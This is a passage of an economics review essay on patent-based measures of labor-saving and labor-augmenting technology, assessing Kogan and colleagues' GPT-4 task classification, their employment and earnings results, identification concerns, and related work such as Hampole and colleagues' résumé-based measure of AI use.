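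The most serious objection is that GPT-4's classifications may reflect hindsight. Kogan and colleagues regard routineness as a permanent property of a task. In their view, booking an airline ticket was always routine, even though machines could not do it until communications improved. But GPT-4 was trained on text written after computers had taken over much office work, so it may class a task as routine because that text describes software that does it. Kogan and colleagues acknowledge that the current state of technology may have influenced GPT-4's answers.

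If it did, the test against employment would be partly circular. Tasks that machines had already taken over would be more likely to be counted on the labor-saving side, and jobs full of such tasks would have shrunk because machines had taken them over. The prompt makes this more likely because it defines routine tasks partly by whether machines can perform them. The correlation of 0.81 does little to rule this out, because the O*NET ratings behind it date from 2010, also after decades of computerization.

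The experience division is a better safeguard against hindsight. For it, GPT-4 judges only how long a task takes to learn, from a prompt that doesn't mention machines, yet the results for employment and earnings are similar. Hindsight could still affect GPT-4's answers, but less directly. The main comparisons also remove anything that affects a whole occupation in a given year, including a general decline in jobs whose automation is described in GPT-4's training data. The remaining risk, that hindsight distorts comparisons between industries, seems smaller.

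### Other ways to identify labor-augmenting technology

*New Frontiers*, by David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller, avoids classifying tasks as routine. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published it in 2024, according to IDEAS, an economics database. Seegmiller also co-wrote *Technology and Labor Displacement*, and the two papers match text in related ways, but *New Frontiers* identifies augmentation from a different text, the job titles that people write on their census forms. It counts a patent as augmenting if the patent resembles an occupation's job titles, and as automating if it resembles the DOT descriptions of the occupation's tasks.

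The reasoning is that a title such as "wind turbine technician" indicates what a worker provides or specializes in, while the DOT describes the steps of the work. An invention related to the service may create demand for new specialties, and an invention related to the steps may replace the worker who performs them. Augmentation in *New Frontiers* therefore mainly means creating new kinds of work. For Kogan and colleagues, it means that technology complements labor in an occupation's existing tasks. An invention could create new kinds of work without complementing labor in existing tasks, or the reverse, so the two measures needn't agree.

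*New Frontiers* doesn't need a language model to judge which tasks are routine, which removes the problem of hindsight in that step. But it infers a patent's effect from the kind of text the patent resembles. Its automation measure uses all of an occupation's DOT tasks, including those where a machine would probably be only a tool.

Since *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Papanikolaou, Schmidt and Seegmiller have tried another approach with Hampole. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025) studies AI from 2010 to 2023 without dividing tasks into routine and non-routine. In its model, AI saves labor in the tasks it affects, and the effect on a job depends on the mean and concentration of exposure across the job's tasks. Liu and colleagues later used the same two quantities in their two-century measure. The 2025 paper still assumes the direction of AI's effect on each task,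 because it treats AI as a replacement for labor wherever text describing AI matches text describing a task.

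## Tests against employment and earnings, and what the measure misses

If technology replaces labor in routine tasks and assists it in non-routine ones, jobs with high labor-saving exposure should later lose employment or pay compared with similar jobs, and jobs with high labor-augmenting exposure should gain. Kogan and colleagues test both predictions in the November 2025 revision, first on groups of workers and then on individuals.

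### Employment and pay in exposed jobs

The group test uses US census data for 1980, 1990 and 2000, and survey data from 2008 to 2012 in place of a 2010 census. Each of its 64,500 observations is one occupation–industry cell followed over a decade. The main outcome is growth in the cell's wage bill, the total pay of its workers. Kogan and colleagues control for the cell's initial employment and wages and for its workers' age, sex and education.

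They also control for anything that affects a whole industry or a whole occupation in a given decade. Suppose total employment in the economy stays flat, but banks cut 5 percent of their jobs and bookkeeping jobs fall by 10 percent across all industries. Bookkeeping employment in banks should then fall by about 15 percent. If it falls by 19 percent, only the extra 4 percentage points can count as an effect of bank bookkeepers' exposure.

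The table shows the estimated change over ten years when a cell's exposure is at the 90th percentile rather than the median. The columns marked "instrument" use only the part of exposure predicted by earlier breakthroughs in other technology fields. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Outcome | Labor-saving | Labor-saving (instrument) | Labor-augmenting | Labor-augmenting (instrument) |
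|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage bill | −4.6% | −4.3% | +9.1% | +6.7% |
| Employment | −3.9% | −2.7%* | +8.3% | +7.1% |
| Average earnings | −0.7% | −1.7% | +0.8%* | −0.4%* |

As predicted, the wage bill falls with exposure to labor-saving technology and rises with exposure to labor-augmenting technology, mostly because the number of jobs changes. The same pattern holds when tasks are instead divided by the experience they require, with changes of −5.7 and +7.6 percent, respectively. The evidence that labor-saving technology reduces employment is weaker, because the estimated fall is no longer statistically significant with the instrument.

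Each estimate holds the other kind of exposure constant, but many jobs are exposed to both. For a cell at the 90th percentile on both measures, the two main estimates imply a wage bill about 4.5 percent higher than for a cell at the median on both. High labor-saving exposure therefore doesn't mean a job will shrink overall.

### Earnings of individual workers

Average pay in a cell can be misleading because the workers in the cell change. If badly paid clerks lose their jobs, the average pay of clerks rises even if none of those who remain earn more. Kogan and colleagues therefore use Social Security earnings records linked to a household survey that records people's occupations. They compare each worker's average earnings over the next five years with those over the previous three, and they keep following workers who change employer or occupation. The controls include age and past earnings,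 and the test has about 1.2 million observations.

For incumbents, the people already in a job, moving from median to 90th-percentile exposure lowers earnings by 2.1 percent for labor-saving technology and 1.3 percent for labor-augmenting technology. (These figures are from the paper's table. Its running text gives larger ranges, 2.2 to 2.9 percent and 1 to 1.7 percent.)

The paper's conclusion describes the labor-saving loss as "over ten times larger" than the estimate from average earnings, but the tables don't support this. Average earnings in a cell fell by 0.7 percent over ten years, or roughly 0.4 percent over five. The loss for individuals is five to six times the five-year figure.

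A small average loss can also include large losses for a few people. The records don't show why someone left an employer, so Kogan and colleagues count a departure as job loss if the worker's earnings growth was also in the bottom fifth for that year. Labor-saving exposure raises the chance of such a job loss within five years by 1.1 percentage points, from a base of about 18 percent. Workers who lose their jobs typically earn about 60 percent less than before, enough to account for half of the average loss. Some of this drop follows from the definition of job loss, which requires low earnings growth.

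Workers already doing non-routine tasks earned less after exposure to labor-augmenting technology. This is hard to reconcile with the label, since in the model better tools for those tasks raise the pay for them. Kogan and colleagues answer that a new technology can increase demand for an occupation while making its current workers' skills outdated. For example, an experienced drafter who is quick at the drawing board may have little advantage once the firm buys design software, and the firm may prefer a newcomer who trained on it.

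Two patterns support this explanation, and the first is that new entrants gain. Kogan and colleagues compared the later earnings of workers who moved into an industry with the earlier earnings of similar incumbents matched to them. Higher labor-augmenting exposure raised the entrants' relative earnings by 4.1 percent, while labor-saving exposure had no significant effect. Gains for entrants can also explain why average pay in the cell hardly changes. Suppose everyone in a group of 100 earned $50,000. If 80 incumbents now earn $49,500 and 20 entrants earn $52,000, the average is still $50,000.

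The two kinds of exposure also differ in whose earnings they reduce. Labor-augmenting exposure has almost no effect on workers aged 25 to 35 but lowers the earnings of older workers by about 1.7 percent. The best-paid 5 percent of workers within an occupation and industry lose 4.6 percent, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.9 percent for the lowest-paid quarter. Older workers and the best-paid workers are likely to have the most skill in the old technology. Losses from labor-saving technology, by contrast, are similar at all pay levels and show no steady pattern by age. If the labor-augmenting measure were just capturing labor-saving exposure, the two kinds of loss should fall on the same people.

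The evidence on entrants is the weaker of the two. It comes from only 57,500 observations, and the data don't show exactly when people changed occupation. Able workers may also choose to move into growing jobs, as Kogan and colleagues acknowledge. With the instrument and the full set of controls, neither the entrants' gain nor the average incumbent's loss from labor-augmenting technology is significant at the 5 percent level. The loss for the best-paid workers is significant at that level.

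Kogan and colleagues also allowed skills to become outdated in their model and chose the strength of this effect to fit these results. The model still produces a loss of only 3.0 percent for the best-paid group, compared with 4.6 percent in the data. Outdated skills are a plausible explanation, but they limit what the label "labor-augmenting" means, because a technology can be labor-augmenting for an occupation and still harm many of the people in it.

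### Did technology cause the changes?

Exposure could be a response to the labor market. If a shortage pushes up wages in some job, firms have a reason to invent machines for it. When wages later return to normal, the machines will seem to have reduced them. Firms might also be cutting their use of a kind of labor for other reasons, and choosing their research to suit.

The shift-share instrument is meant to exclude such cases. Breakthroughs in one field often lead to breakthroughs in related fields years later, whatever is happening to a particular group of workers. Liu and colleagues, who use a similar instrument, give the example of breakthroughs in information storage, which led to improvements in computing during the 1980s and 1990s.

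For each technology field, Kogan and colleagues predict the year's number of breakthroughs from those in other fields five to twenty years earlier. Fields with more similar patents get more weight. They then look back five to ten years to see how closely the field's breakthroughs from a given industry matched an occupation's tasks. Combining the two gives

predicted exposure = task share × sum over fields of (earlier match × predicted breakthroughs)

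The task share is the routine or non-routine share, as in the exposure formula. Suppose an occupation has a routine share of 0.6 and earlier matches with only two fields, 0.02 for the first and 0.01 for the second. If the predicted numbers of breakthroughs in those fields are 100 and 50, the occupation's predicted labor-saving exposure is 0.6 × (0.02 × 100 + 0.01 × 50) = 1.5.

The method works only if the earlier breakthroughs in other fields are unrelated to later labor-market shocks in the exposed jobs. This assumption is often reasonable, since the inventors of a storage device in 1975 were probably not responding to bank clerks' wages in 1990. But it fails if the earlier breakthroughs affected the same workers in another way, for instance by improving communications so that firms could move clerical work abroad. The prediction also uses some information from the year being predicted,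 because the weights on other fields depend partly on the text of that year's patents.

Kogan and colleagues also tested whether a worker's earnings growth over five years predicts the job's exposure two to five years later. They found little relation for either kind of technology, which is evidence against the idea that firms direct inventions at workers whose pay has recently risen fast. The result doesn't rule out that firms develop some inventions because they expect a labor shortage.

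In a 2023 working paper, Dechezleprêtre, Hémous, Olsen and Zanella did find that firms develop more automation technology in response to wage differences. Kogan and colleagues suggest that their results differ because the 2023 paper uses a narrower measure of automation and studies Europe, where wages are probably less flexible.

### Invention is not adoption

A patent shows that someone invented a technology, but not when employers began to use it. The measure counts an invention only when its patent is granted, typically after a three-year wait. The firm that invented it may already be using it by then, while other firms may adopt it many years later.

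Kogan and colleagues use order clerks, who process purchase orders, to illustrate the problem. After the clerks' exposure to labor-saving technology surged in the 1990s, their hourly wages fell by about 20 percent relative to those of other clerks. The sequence fits the labor-saving label, but the changes were gradual, with no sharp break that could be tied to the arrival of a particular technology. Something else could have caused a similar slow decline. Average wages might also have fallen because the better-paid clerks left.

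Kogan and colleagues accept that the timing contains considerable error. They have no direct data on adoption, so they rely on the instrument, the individual earnings records and comparisons between industries. Over ten years instead of five, incumbents' losses are slightly larger, at 2.4 percent for labor-saving exposure and 1.7 percent for labor-augmenting exposure. This is somewhat reassuring, because an error of a few years matters less over a longer period.

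### Technology used in other industries

The measure assigns each patent to the industry of the firm that owns it. This works for a carmaker that improves its own assembly line, but not for a software company that sells a loan-processing system to banks. The patent raises exposure in the software industry, while the loan officers who use the system work in banking. If a firm operates in several industries, the measure assigns all its patents to the industry where it has the most employees.

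The problem could be large, because information and communication technology accounts for over 80 percent of the breakthrough patents. In an alternative version, Kogan and colleagues use government input–output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. If banks buy 5 percent of the software industry's output, each software breakthrough also counts in banking, at 5 percent of its normal weight.

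With this version, the wage bill falls 5.4 percent for labor-saving exposure and rises 9.2 percent for labor-augmenting exposure, close to the original results. Incumbents' losses are also similar, at 2.1 percent from labor-saving technology and 1.1 percent from labor-augmenting technology, although the second is no longer significant.

The correction is rough because it uses purchasing patterns from 2012 for the whole period, and an industry's total purchases don't show which inventions it uses. It also leaves the patent's full weight in the industry that owns it, even if nobody there uses the invention. In their two-century study, Liu and colleagues link inventions to industries more directly by asking a language model which industries are likely to use each one. But they measure workers' exposure only by occupation, so their method doesn't show how exposure differs between industries.

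### Technology without patents

Firms keep some inventions secret and never patent many improvements in software or working methods. Liu and colleagues concede that patents are incomplete, but defend them as a consistent record going back to the mid-nineteenth century. That consistency helps when comparing periods, but less when comparing an industry that patents heavily with one that doesn't.

When Kogan and colleagues fit the model to their results, they allow for error in each industry's average exposure, partly because industries differ in how much they patent. In the best fit, the error varies slightly more than true exposure does, by a ratio of 1.08 to 1. Noise would then account for more than half of the variance in measured industry exposure. This rough estimate depends on the model being right, but it is a reason to trust comparisons between industries less than comparisons within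 them.

If an industry patents almost nothing, all its occupations have exposure near zero, so even comparisons within that industry miss the differences between them.

### Relative effects and total jobs

The controls for industry and occupation make the comparisons more credible, but they also remove any effect that all the compared jobs share. If employment growth is 4 percentage points lower in exposed jobs than in others, exposed jobs may have shrunk by 4 percent while the others did not change, or grown by 6 percent while the others grew by 10. The estimates are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether technology reduced the total number of jobs.

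Kogan and colleagues recover part of the missing effect by using broader industry controls, which let them compare related industries. When an industry's average exposure rises by one standard deviation, earnings growth over the next five years is 2.5 percent higher for workers throughout the industry. Directly exposed workers still lose relative to their colleagues, by 2.8 percent for labor-saving technology and 2.0 percent for labor-augmenting technology. New technology can therefore benefit an industry's workers in general while harming those whose tasks it affects. This test still compares industries within the same broad sector, and it tracks earnings, so it doesn't measure total employment either.

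### Measuring AI use after 2007

The exposure series ends in 2007, before firms made much use of modern AI. The need to wait for later patents only partly explains the 2007 cutoff, since with a five-year window the series could now run to about 2020. For AI, Kogan and colleagues have instead turned to models. In their slides, they propose using their model to "speculate" about AI's effects on earnings and employment.

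Liu and colleagues simulate a future in which AI takes over cognitive tasks that need little experience. Demand then shifts toward occupations with lower pay, less education and more men, which reverses the pattern of the twentieth century. The forecast depends on this assumption about AI and could change if AI also took over expert work.

Hampole and colleagues measure AI use directly, from the online résumés of people who build AI systems for their employers. They searched job descriptions for AI-related terms and used a language model to extract what each system was for. One JPMorgan employee's résumé, for example, yielded the forecasting of risk and fraud in lending. The search produced more than a million uses of AI from about 500,000 positions. Hampole and colleagues then compared these with some 20,000 task descriptions from O*NET, and counted a use as relevant to a task if their similarity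 was in the top 5 percent. The exposure of a task within a firm is

task exposure = share of the firm's AI uses relevant to the task × log(1 + number of AI uses)

If a firm has 20 AI uses and three are relevant to a task, the task's exposure is 0.15 × log 21, or about 0.46. Even two accountants in the same industry can have different exposures because their employers use AI for different things, whereas the patent measure would give them the same exposure.

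Hampole and colleagues use job advertisements to check their assumption that AI replaces labor. When a task's exposure rises by one standard deviation, the firm's demand for related skills falls by 2 percent relative to other tasks. In the main employment results, when the average exposure of an occupation's tasks rises by one standard deviation, the occupation's share of the firm's employment falls by about 14.5 percent over five years. When exposure becomes one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks, that share rises by about 7.5 percent. Firms that adopt AI also grow faster, so Hampole and colleagues find only modest effects on overall employment, despite strong substitution in individual tasks.

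Across groups of firms defined by sector and size, their measure has a correlation of 0.9 with a Census Bureau survey of AI use, although this doesn't show that it is equally accurate for individual firms. The correlation between AI use and AI patents is only 0.36 among firms with similar employment and total patenting. Hampole and colleagues point out that many AI systems combine standard algorithms with a firm's own data, which makes them hard to patent. Extending the patent series to recent years would therefore probably still miss much of the AI that firms use. No independent study seems to have compared patent-based exposure with recorded adoption across occupations.

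Résumés overrepresent professionals and younger workers, and the main analysis covers only publicly listed companies. The method also misses AI that a firm buys without employing anyone to develop it. The data end in 2023, so they largely exclude generative AI, which many workers can use without help from a specialist.
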